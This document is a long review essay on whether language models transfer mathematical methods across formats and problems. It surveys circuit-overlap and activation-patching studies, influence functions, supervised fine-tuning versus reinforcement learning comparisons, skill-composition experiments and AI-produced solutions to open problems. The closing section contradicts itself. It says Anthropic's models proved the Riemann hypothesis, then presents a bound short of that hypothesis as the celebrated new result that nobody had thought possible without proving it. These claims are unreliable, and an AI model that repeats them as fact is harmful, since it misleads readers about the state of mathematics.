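| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 | 25 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 | 14 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 | 13 |

Models do better in the formats with more overlap, but there are only three formats, and the amount of training text in each language could produce the same ranking. Comparing models is more informative. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit scored higher in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (0.58) and not statistically significant in Italian (0.47). But there were only 13 models, and better training could easily explain both the overlap and the accuracy.

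The failures may also lower the overlap. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues located one digit circuit using 1,600 problems the model solved and another using 400 it failed. The circuit from solved problems predicted success on problems in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, but the circuit from failed problems hardly did (−0.05 to 0.11). Failed problems therefore seem to be a poor guide to the neurons a model uses when it calculates correctly. The median model fails 93% of the Italian sums, so its Italian circuit comes mostly from failures. The overlap could then be low even if the model uses its digit neurons whenever it succeeds.

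### Predicting single answers

The researchers also predicted whether a model would answer individual problems correctly. They used the sum of a problem's scores over the neurons in the digit circuit, which they call circuit loading. Models more often answered correctly on problems with a higher loading. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in correctness.

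The models almost always failed when the loading was low and succeeded more often when it was high, but a high loading still left the outcome uncertain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. This is partly because accuracy was low overall. Someone who predicted that the median model would fail every Italian sum would be right 93% of the time. But the loading is still informative when accuracy is higher, since the follow-up on Llama used sets in which the model had solved 80% of the problems.

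To check the estimates, the researchers applied activation patching to the whole digit circuit. This restored more of the preference for the original answer on problems the model had solved than on problems it had failed, and the effect was much larger than with random neurons. So the digit circuit influences the answer more when the answer is right. The researchers did not try making a model use the circuit more on problems it was failing, so the test doesn't show that greater use would have led to the right answer.

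Entropy, a much simpler measure than loading, predicts errors at least as well. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English (against 11.0% for loading), 20.4% in Spanish (against 5.3%) and 11.1% in Italian (against 6.0%). Loading added some information beyond entropy in all three languages, but anyone who only wants to know which answers to distrust could start with entropy, which requires no access to neurons.

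### A common core in symbols, stories and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, put more weight on what formats share. They gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Format affected accuracy here too. The smallest model solved 21% of multiplications in symbols, 48% in word problems and 73% in code.

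For each format and operation, the researchers ranked neurons by importance using attribution patching, then re-ranked the top candidates using activation patching, with only problems the model had solved. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined as lower-ranked neurons were included.

Naganna and colleagues tested the shared neurons of the 8-billion-parameter model by keeping only these neurons active in the MLPs from layer 16 on and replacing the activity of all the others with its average. For addition and subtraction, the score of the right answer returned almost to normal when they drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 of the roughly 14,000 in each layer. When they instead removed only the shared neurons, the score fell quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.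 Both tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so the results concern only the last part of the computation.

In the third test, the researchers took calculations that the model had solved as code or as a word problem but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures arise because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the formats use different circuits.

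But the transplant may simply carry the answer. A transplant from a different calculation would help to test this. Suppose the model fails 44 + 22 in symbols, and the researchers copy in activity from a run where it solved 31 + 25 as code. If the model then answers 56, the neurons carry a finished result. If it answers 66, the transplant has only helped it to add. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched numbers, but their text gives results only for the random neurons.

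Their other findings suggest that much of what they copied was the answer. When they classified the patterns that the shared addition neurons respond to, nearly four fifths of the labels concerned the result, such as its range or last digits, rather than the two numbers being added. A simple classifier could also recover the answer from the model's internal values from layer 19 on, well within the range of the transplant. The repair therefore shows that the model represents results similarly across formats and can use a result from one format in another. It doesn't show where the failed run went wrong, which could have been much earlier, when the model processed the problem.

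### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Naganna and colleagues located their circuits on problems the models solved, while de Varda and colleagues included every problem, and their models failed most of them in the verbal formats. Naganna and colleagues' models also always had to answer in digits, with a single token. In de Varda and colleagues' verbal formats, the example was in words, so the models should have answered in words too, often with several tokens. Both groups examined neurons at the last token before the answer, so de Varda and colleagues were comparing the position before "66" with the position before "sixty" or "sesenta".

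Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared digits with English number words using a method that depends less on counting shared parts. For each task, they kept the most important 2.5% of connections between components, rather than looking for single neurons. They then ran the model on one task with the connections found for another, overwriting all the rest with values from a different problem. A score of 0 means the model does no better than when given the wrong problem, and 1 means it does as well as the intact model.

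| Model | Digits, digit circuit | Digits, word circuit | Words, word circuit | Words, digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In four of the five models, the two circuits are nearly interchangeable, although they share only a modest fraction of their connections. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections contribute much of the computation in several tasks. Counting shared parts gives these connections no extra weight, so the researchers caution that low overlap is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms. The same may be true of the one-quarter overlap between the neurons for digits and English words in de Varda and colleagues' study.

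Some of this common machinery may only read and write numbers. Turning "two times one plus three" into "2 * 1 + 3" involves no calculation, yet in Qwen3-8B the circuit for it scored 0.54 on digit sums, close to the digit circuit's 0.60. When Kisako and colleagues used smaller circuits, with just enough connections for each task, the spelling circuits worked less well on other tasks.

The same experiment included grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Arithmetic circuits were almost useless for these in Qwen3-8B, scoring between −0.01 and 0.07, while the grammar circuits still scored 0.23 to 0.29 on digit sums. The researchers also looked for a common parsing mechanism, since "2 + 3 × 1" and "cute cats sleep" both have parts that belong together. The circuit for parsing expressions scored only 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. So the sharing between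 digits and number words is not something any two tasks would show.

Accuracy differs between formats even when the circuits are interchangeable. Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0% of the sums right in digits and 85.2% in words. Qwen3-1.7B got 82.2% right in digits and 45.4% in words. These scores are much higher than de Varda and colleagues' median for English, probably because the numbers were smaller and only the first token of an answer counted.

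### Finding the operation and computing the result

A word problem also requires the solver to work out which operation to use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested this step separately from the calculation. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked models to find her pay, to calculate 12 × (50/60), and to give the formula x × (y/60) when letters replaced the numbers in the problem.

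On GSM8K, seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters were better at writing the formula for a problem than at calculating its value without writing out their steps. Llama-3-8B gave the right formula for 45.7% of the problems and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8%. When the four largest models could write out their steps, their accuracy rose by an average of 58.7 percentage points on calculations but only 6.7 on formulas written with letters.

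Cheng and colleagues argue that a wrong answer to a reworded problem may be an arithmetic error rather than a failure of reasoning, which fits the reruns of GSM-Symbolic. But comparing how well models write a formula with how well they calculate its value favours the formula. A model writes a formula one token at a time and can use what it has already written as a kind of working, while a model that must give only the value has to do every step at once. On SVAMP, a collection of single-step problems, even small models calculated well and often did worse at writing the formula.

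In Llama-3-8B, the two steps happen one after the other. The operation appears at the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers follow in layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs produce the result from layer 18 on. Feucht and colleagues found the 28 shared neurons in layer 18 too, in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

To transfer the operation without the numbers, Cheng and colleagues then copied internal values from a problem in letters, whose answer was x − y, into a problem about 5 + 3. The model's preference shifted from 8 to 2. This worked about equally well when the two problems had unrelated stories. So at this stage of processing, the model represents subtraction independently of the story and the numbers, in a form that later layers can apply to a different problem. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than the repaired errors in Naganna and colleagues' study, because a problem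 in letters has no numerical answer to carry over.

Formats differ more in how the numbers reach the last token. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much communication between tokens from Llama-3-8B as they could while keeping its sums accurate. The last token needed to receive information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, and the rest of the computation could happen there without them. The stripped-down model kept 99.5% of the original's correct answers to sums of three numbers.

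| Form of the problem | Full model correct (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100 | 100 |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| John has A cookies, Jane has B; how many together | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| A Python program that prints a + b | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The full model solves all four forms almost perfectly, but stories and programs evidently require more communication between tokens, or require it earlier. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra components to understand these two forms. Naganna and colleagues would not have seen this difference, because they did not alter the attention heads or early layers. The two results are compatible if a model processes each format differently at first and then computes the answer with mostly the same neurons.

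### Where reworded problems go wrong

If formats differ mainly in how a model processes the input, errors on reworded problems should begin early in the model's computation. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the origin of such errors in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They changed the names or number formats in GSM8K problems, for example rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars", and counted how often a right answer became wrong. This happened in 45.1% of the pairs of original and changed problems for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing number formats did more harm than changing names.

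These rates are surprisingly high, given that most models in the GSM-Symbolic reruns lost only a few points when both names and numbers changed. But the rates leave out changes from wrong to right, and some of the errors may come from the rewritten questions or the marking.

When a model failed the new version of a problem, its internal predictions for the two versions diverged at an earlier layer than when it did not fail. In Mistral-7B, for example, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average for failures and 11.6 otherwise. Han and colleagues then took 60 failures from each model and, at the tokens where the versions differed, replaced the internal values with those from the original problem. This repaired 43 of the failures in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's errors are localized, while the other two models' errors are spread through the network.

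This explanation doesn't easily account for Qwen's zero. If the two versions line up token by token, overwriting the changed tokens in the first layers nearly recreates the original question, which the model had solved. But "$5" and "5 dollars" don't line up, so the copied values may have ended up in the wrong places. If so, the difference between the models could partly reflect how each one splits text into tokens.

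A general correction repaired far fewer failures than copying did. When Han and colleagues added the average difference between original and reworded problems to a model's internal values, they repaired 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Switching off the MLPs in a single layer repaired 46 of Llama's 60 failures, 29 of Qwen's and 21 of Mistral's, counting a failure as repaired if any layer worked. With around 30 layers to try, some of these repairs were probably luck. The repairs suggest that many of the wrong answers scored only slightly higher than the right ones.

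*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) tested how irrelevant clauses affect Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, when it can write out its steps. Adding a distracting clause lowered its accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0%. A neutral clause with the same numbers lowered it to 89.8%, and one without numbers lowered it to 94.1%. The drop therefore came mostly from what the distracting clause seemed to mean, though numbers alone did some harm.

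To find where in the model a distracting clause does harm, Qu and Gomes used a question that the model solved with a harmless clause but failed with a distracting one. They copied the internal values for the whole question from the solved version into the failed one. Copying at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the question. When two questions differed only in their numbers, copying still had a large effect at layer 39. Qu and Gomes conclude that the distracting clause disrupts the model's choice of operations, which happens before it fills in the numbers.

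They also identified 134 attention heads that reduce the model's use of the distracting clause. Doubling the output of these heads fixed 51% of the failures, but doubling 163 heads that increase its use fixed 33%, and doubling random heads fixed 19%. Part of the improvement therefore comes simply from disturbing the model, as in Han and colleagues' single-layer test. The researchers chose the heads by examining failures of the same kind, so the gain on new problems might be smaller. Some of the clauses may have been ambiguous, as in the earlier attempt to recreate Apple's test.

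### From single sums to long solutions

In most of these experiments, the model answers at once, which is not how people use it for harder problems. Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.1% of Qu and Gomes's ordinary word problems without writing out its steps and 95.0% when it did. A model that writes out its steps can also convert an unfamiliar format into a familiar one. All five of Kisako and colleagues' models could begin converting a sum from words to digits without a single error. If a model rewrote "forty-four plus twenty-two" as 44 + 22 before adding, much of the gap between formats might disappear.

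Each written calculation in a long solution is also short, and the model probably uses the same arithmetic neurons for it. But a model can make an error in one step and still reach the right answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted a wrong calculation into models' written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. The larger models must often have noticed or worked around the error, an ability that a study of single sums can't detect.

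Choosing a method is also much simpler in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues' main tests involved four possible operations, and Llama-3-8B solved only 16.5% of their problems with two operations in a row. Qu and Gomes examined longer plans, but copied these plans between versions of the same story with one step added. An equivalent test for the Putnam rewrites would copy a plan from one problem into another with a different setting and check whether the model followed it through several pages of algebra.

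## Which kinds of training make methods transfer?

Language models usually learn in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates solutions written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, a program scores them (often by checking only the final answer), and training makes the better ones more likely. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with different data, but pretraining usually takes too much, so they have to study its effects less directly.

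### What models take from pretraining

An influence function estimates how much one training document changed a model's answer. The direct test would be to remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer became less likely, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The estimate uses gradients instead. A text's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would make that text likelier. The influence of a document on an answer is then

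influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document),

where each g is a gradient and H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. The score is positive if learning the document also pushes the weights towards the answer.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions required doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

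Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with slope questions about other points. The same was true within three of the four combinations of model and task. For factual questions, the models mostly relied on different documents for each question.

The influential documents also differed in content. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The top 100 documents for slope questions often explained the method instead. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents turned up for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

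Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models draw on procedures when they reason, unlike when they retrieve facts. The missing answers are weaker support for this than they seem, because there was often little to retrieve. A search of part of the sample found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though it found intermediate steps for 13 of them in documents that weren't among the most influential. The correlations are better evidence, since they mostly disappeared for control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. But they concern near transfer, from finding the slope between one pair of points to finding it between another. Influence scores for slope questions generally didn't correlate with those for other kinds of problem.

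A later test casts some doubt on what such scores measure. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average they did, but success varied widely. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target property, while for facts the best figure was 35%. Most of the other sentences were related more loosely, such as by mentioning Paris but not France. A document about slopes could likewise score highly for its notation or layout. The test used much smaller models and no mathematics, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

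Ruis and colleagues also found far more computer code among the influential documents than expected by chance. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) compared small models pretrained on either code or web text and then given the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 new problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved 26. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), an early phase of training on abstract data even improved scores on common-sense questions. Pretraining on one kind of material can evidently make another easier to learn, though neither result identifies a method the two share.

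### Training on the problems that the test rewrites

Li and colleagues, whose ReTRE benchmark moves problems into near and far fields, also compared the two kinds of further training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on problems from the MATH collection and tested it on those problems and their rewrites.

| Training | Original (%) | Near field (%) | Far field (%) | Table (%) | Picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
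| None | 77.5 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100.0 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 85.3 | 76.8 |

Li and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning leads to memorisation, while reinforcement learning improves transfer. But both models were trained on the problems that the rewrites are based on, so the score of 100% measures memory, and the fall from 100% to 47.1% is weak evidence of how well the model transfers a method it has learned. A fairer comparison is with the untrained model on the same rewrites, and by that measure fine-tuning lowered scores by 17.3 points in near fields and 11.5 in far ones.

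The rewrites usually keep the same answer, so a model that recognised the original problem could have repeated the answer from memory. The fine-tuned model mostly failed to do this, which means its memory was tied to the wording. The damage may also come from the style of the solutions it imitated. If these were short, the model may have learned to write out fewer steps.

The overlap makes the success of reinforcement learning harder to interpret. The model may have become better at mathematics, or it may have learned some answers and recognised the problems in their new settings. Recognising them would still involve noticing shared structure, but not a better method. Testing both models on rewrites of problems that neither had trained on would distinguish between these explanations.

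Reinforcement learning also did little to close the gap between originals and rewrites. It raised all five scores by 8 to 10 points, so the near-field gap shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.1, and the far-field gap from 18.0 to 16.3. With 306 problems, changes that small could be due to chance.

### Learning to write one program for every version

If two problems differ only in their numbers, the same program solves both once the numbers are filled in. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to solve GSM8K problems by writing Python. One version of the training used ordinary problems, and the other replaced names and numbers with labelled variables, such as "alice_books", to draw attention to the structure.

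The test had 1,121 original GSM8K problems and 6,701 versions with new numbers. Training on ordinary problems gave almost the same results as training on problems with variables, so the table shows only the latter.

| Model | Originals (%) | New numbers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 83.6 | 69.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 88.2 | 74.6 | 13.7 |
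| Mistral-7B before training | 58.2 | 49.6 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B after training | 60.9 | 53.7 | 7.2 |

The gap hardly shrank, but the models became more consistent. Before training, there were 431 problems where Llama solved the original but failed at least one new version. After training, that number fell to 212, while the number of problems it failed in every version rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues summarise the outcome as "consistency without correctness" and conclude that the training taught templates instead of mathematical structure.

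The paper's own counts suggest a more favourable reading. If we subtract the 431 and the 212 from the originals that Llama solved, the number of problems it got right in every version rises from roughly 500 to nearly 780. This gain far outweighs the 28 additional problems on which Llama always failed.

Part of the gap comes from answers that need rounding. For example, 30 books fill exactly five boxes of six, but 32 books need six boxes, and a program that only divides gives 5.33. This flaw in the method doesn't show up with the original numbers. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the models' answers automatically, Llama's accuracy on the new versions rose to 83.1% after training, only about 5 points below its score on the originals. Faulty answer keys could explain much of the remaining gap, since the researchers estimate that about 8% of the new GSM8K versions have a wrong key. They write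 that removing the faulty versions changed the gaps only modestly, so faulty keys can't fully explain the larger gaps without rounding.

The evidence against broad transfer is stronger. When the trained models solved the same problems in ordinary written steps instead of Python, they were hardly more consistent than before training. On MATH problems with new numbers, Llama's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.6% to 59.9%. The models had learned to write better programs for grade-school problems, but little of this carried over to written steps or to the harder MATH problems.

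### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether practice in mathematics helps with other tasks. They first compared more than 20 open models that had undergone further training. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison.

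They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Each score below is an average over four tests. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions.

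| Training | Mathematics (%) | Other reasoning (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

Most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from a single planning test. On that test, the base model scored 10.7%, the fine-tuned model 68.6% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 65.4%. On the other three tests, fine-tuning raised scores by an average of about 1 point and reinforcement learning by about 10. Either kind of training could also raise scores by giving the base model practice in answering questions in the expected form, without teaching it a method that applies to planning or science.

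The losses on other tasks may have a similar explanation. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3% on a test of recognising invented information, down from 35.7%. Even if it had forgotten how to do this, it should have got some answers right by guessing. When Huan and colleagues asked it to write a resignation email, it filled its response with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong to the long mathematical solutions it had imitated. It seems to have learned a way of working from those solutions and then used it regardless of the task.

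Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had changed each model's predictions. On the instruction-following test, the change was 0.283 for a second fine-tuned model, which had imitated shorter solutions, and 0.019 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. A model that learns from its own attempts needs to change its writing less. That helps explain why reinforcement learning did less harm, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a more general method.

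Later work disputes that the two kinds of training explain the difference. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Huan and colleagues trained for a fairly short time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the view that reinforcement learning generalises better than fine-tuning, using models from the same Qwen family. Reinforcement learning gives a model many attempts at each problem, whereas fine-tuning often uses only a few solutions. When Hou and colleagues based fine-tuning on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, it generalised equally well. Fine-tuning also worked much better with a careful mixture of sources than with solutions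 from a larger model alone, which Huan and colleagues had used. With both changes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning in earlier comparisons may therefore have come mainly from training on more, and more varied, solutions.

### Harder problems, combined skills and unfamiliar strategies

*OMEGA*, a benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), separately tests whether a model can apply a learned skill to a harder problem of the same kind, combine it with another skill, or drop it for a strategy that works better. Computer programs generate the problems from 40 templates. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time.

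Training transferred best to harder problems of the same kind. Before training, the model solved about 30% of a set of logic puzzles. Training on easy ones raised its accuracy by 61 percentage points at the same difficulty and by 53 points one level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains stopped as the problems became harder still. When the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two integers (the largest number that divides both), its accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at the third level but stayed at 3% at the fifth.

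Combining skills worked much less well. One pair of skills consists of finding the greatest common divisor of integers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem is to find the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Training on the separate skills did not improve the model's performance on this combination, and it improved most other combinations by 6 points or less, even when the model had improved greatly on both parts. The pair that improved most gained 15 points, and replacing its skills with related ones reduced the gain.

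The polynomial problem can also be solved without factoring. For the integers, a solver can divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder. The remainders are 658, 329 and 0, and the last nonzero one, 329, is the answer. The same procedure works for polynomials, so a model that had learned it as a general method could have applied it unchanged. But this model scored so low on the harder integer problems that it may never have mastered the procedure.

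For the third kind of transfer, the test problems resemble the training problems but call for another approach. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can do case by case. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Counting cases becomes unmanageable, but a solver can take the 3ⁿ words that unlimited copies would allow and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

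Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. One setting gained 10 points, but the model's solutions show that it had only solved simple cases with the old method. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the familiar method works, but where a different method is needed, accuracy fell by 30 points from about 70%. In this case, training seems to have made the model more likely to use the familiar method where it doesn't work, which is the mistake MATH-Perturb was designed to detect.

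These results come from short training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. The combined problems may also be harder than either part, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed to see how the parts fit together. Still, the contrast between the three kinds of problem is large, and many researchers have since studied the question it raised.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

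Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied this question with arithmetic modulo 11, using an arbitrary symbol for each number. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, a solver can work backwards (3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11) or work forwards to get x + 4 = 3 and solve for x.

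The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both of these strategies on problems with two to five operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies taught first | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

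Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had both strategies went from choosing between them at random to choosing the one that suited each kind of problem. It then became better at carrying them out. The models that had only one strategy never learned the other, and the forward-only model stayed at about 11% on problems that ask for the starting number. This gain is useful because transfer requires choosing a suitable method, among other things, but the model could choose only among methods it already had.

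Krishnamurthy and colleagues also built chains in which the answer to one problem becomes an input to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped greatly if the model had already seen chains of two. Without those examples, it did not help, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

That result is in tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2025). According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they taught models separate functions f and g, and reinforcement learning then helped the models compute new combinations such as f(g(x)). In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning can combine separate skills into new strategies if the model has first mastered each skill through supervised fine-tuning. Their problems combined facts the model remembered with facts in the prompt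 and involved no mathematics.

How reinforcement learning works may explain part of the disagreement. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail, none scores above the average, so none is reinforced. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 92% of the time. Chains of three to five problems may have been too hard a starting point for a model that had never seen a chain, and starting with chains of two could have worked.

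Larger models also benefit from practice with short chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with reinforcement learning on problems joined in pairs, and tests the models on chains of three. Practice with pairs raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the unusual format, but the models did extend what they had practised to longer chains.

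A chain also tells the solver what to do next, whereas in a hard mathematical problem the solver has to find the plan. Finding the plan is the main difficulty in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning on this game carried over to larger sets of numbers and to arrangements of operations that did not appear in training. An arrangement like (a + b) × (c − d), which splits into two parts of equal size, was easier to learn than one like a − (b × (c + d)), where each step is nested inside the next. The model still had difficulty with some nested arrangements.

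Results on more general mathematical problems are less encouraging. *Primitives and Paths* also describes experiments by Qin and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they already had an approach for, while problems that needed a new plan remained difficult. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise saw no new strategies emerge, but they trained a small model for at most 1,000 steps. They note that longer training on hard problems appears to produce some new strategies.

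## Do models reuse known methods when they solve open problems?

By the end of November 2026, AI models had solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. One OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 others, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have memorised the answers to these problems, so the lower scores on rewritten Putnam problems can't mean that models only solve problems they have seen before.

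A model can solve an open problem without transfer, though, by using a new idea or extending a standard method within its usual field. To distinguish these cases from far transfer, we need to know where the methods came from. Mathematicians have only begun to trace these origins, but in a few cases an expert or the paper itself has identified at least part of what the model borrowed.

### One trick, two distant problems

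On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Within two days, the mathematics website Proofs and Prompts had collected first impressions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One contributor, Roman Sauer, found one of his own tricks in the solutions to both problem 207 and problem 335, which he considers as far apart as two problems can be.

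A manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does. The trick replaces a manifold with a layered object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems such as a stirred liquid behave in the long run. Sauer had already brought this construction into geometry. He and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on a large-scale version of curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in another paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and drew on both papers.

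The link between ergodic theory and geometry was therefore already in the literature, and the model's contribution was to apply it to two more problems. Sauer knows the technique very well, and he was "stunned" by where the model applied it. His surprise is good evidence of far transfer, although he wrote before anyone had had time to study the proofs closely. It is weaker evidence that the model used something the two problems have in common, because it may have found the same papers separately for each problem.

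### Fitting old tools together

The most celebrated result in the October release is about prime numbers. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below x, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. If none has a real part above s, the error is at most roughly xˢ. The Riemann hypothesis is that this condition holds for s = 1/2, but nobody had proved that it holds for any s below 1.

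OpenAI's model proved it for s = 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new bound limits the error in estimating that count to about 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

The 199-page proof contains a new sieve, a way of counting the numbers left after removing multiples of certain primes. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote one verdict on the proof's originality, "nothing much", and put a question mark after it. They also cite the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined that so much could be proved without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both assessments can be right, because the way to join two familiar methods may be new.

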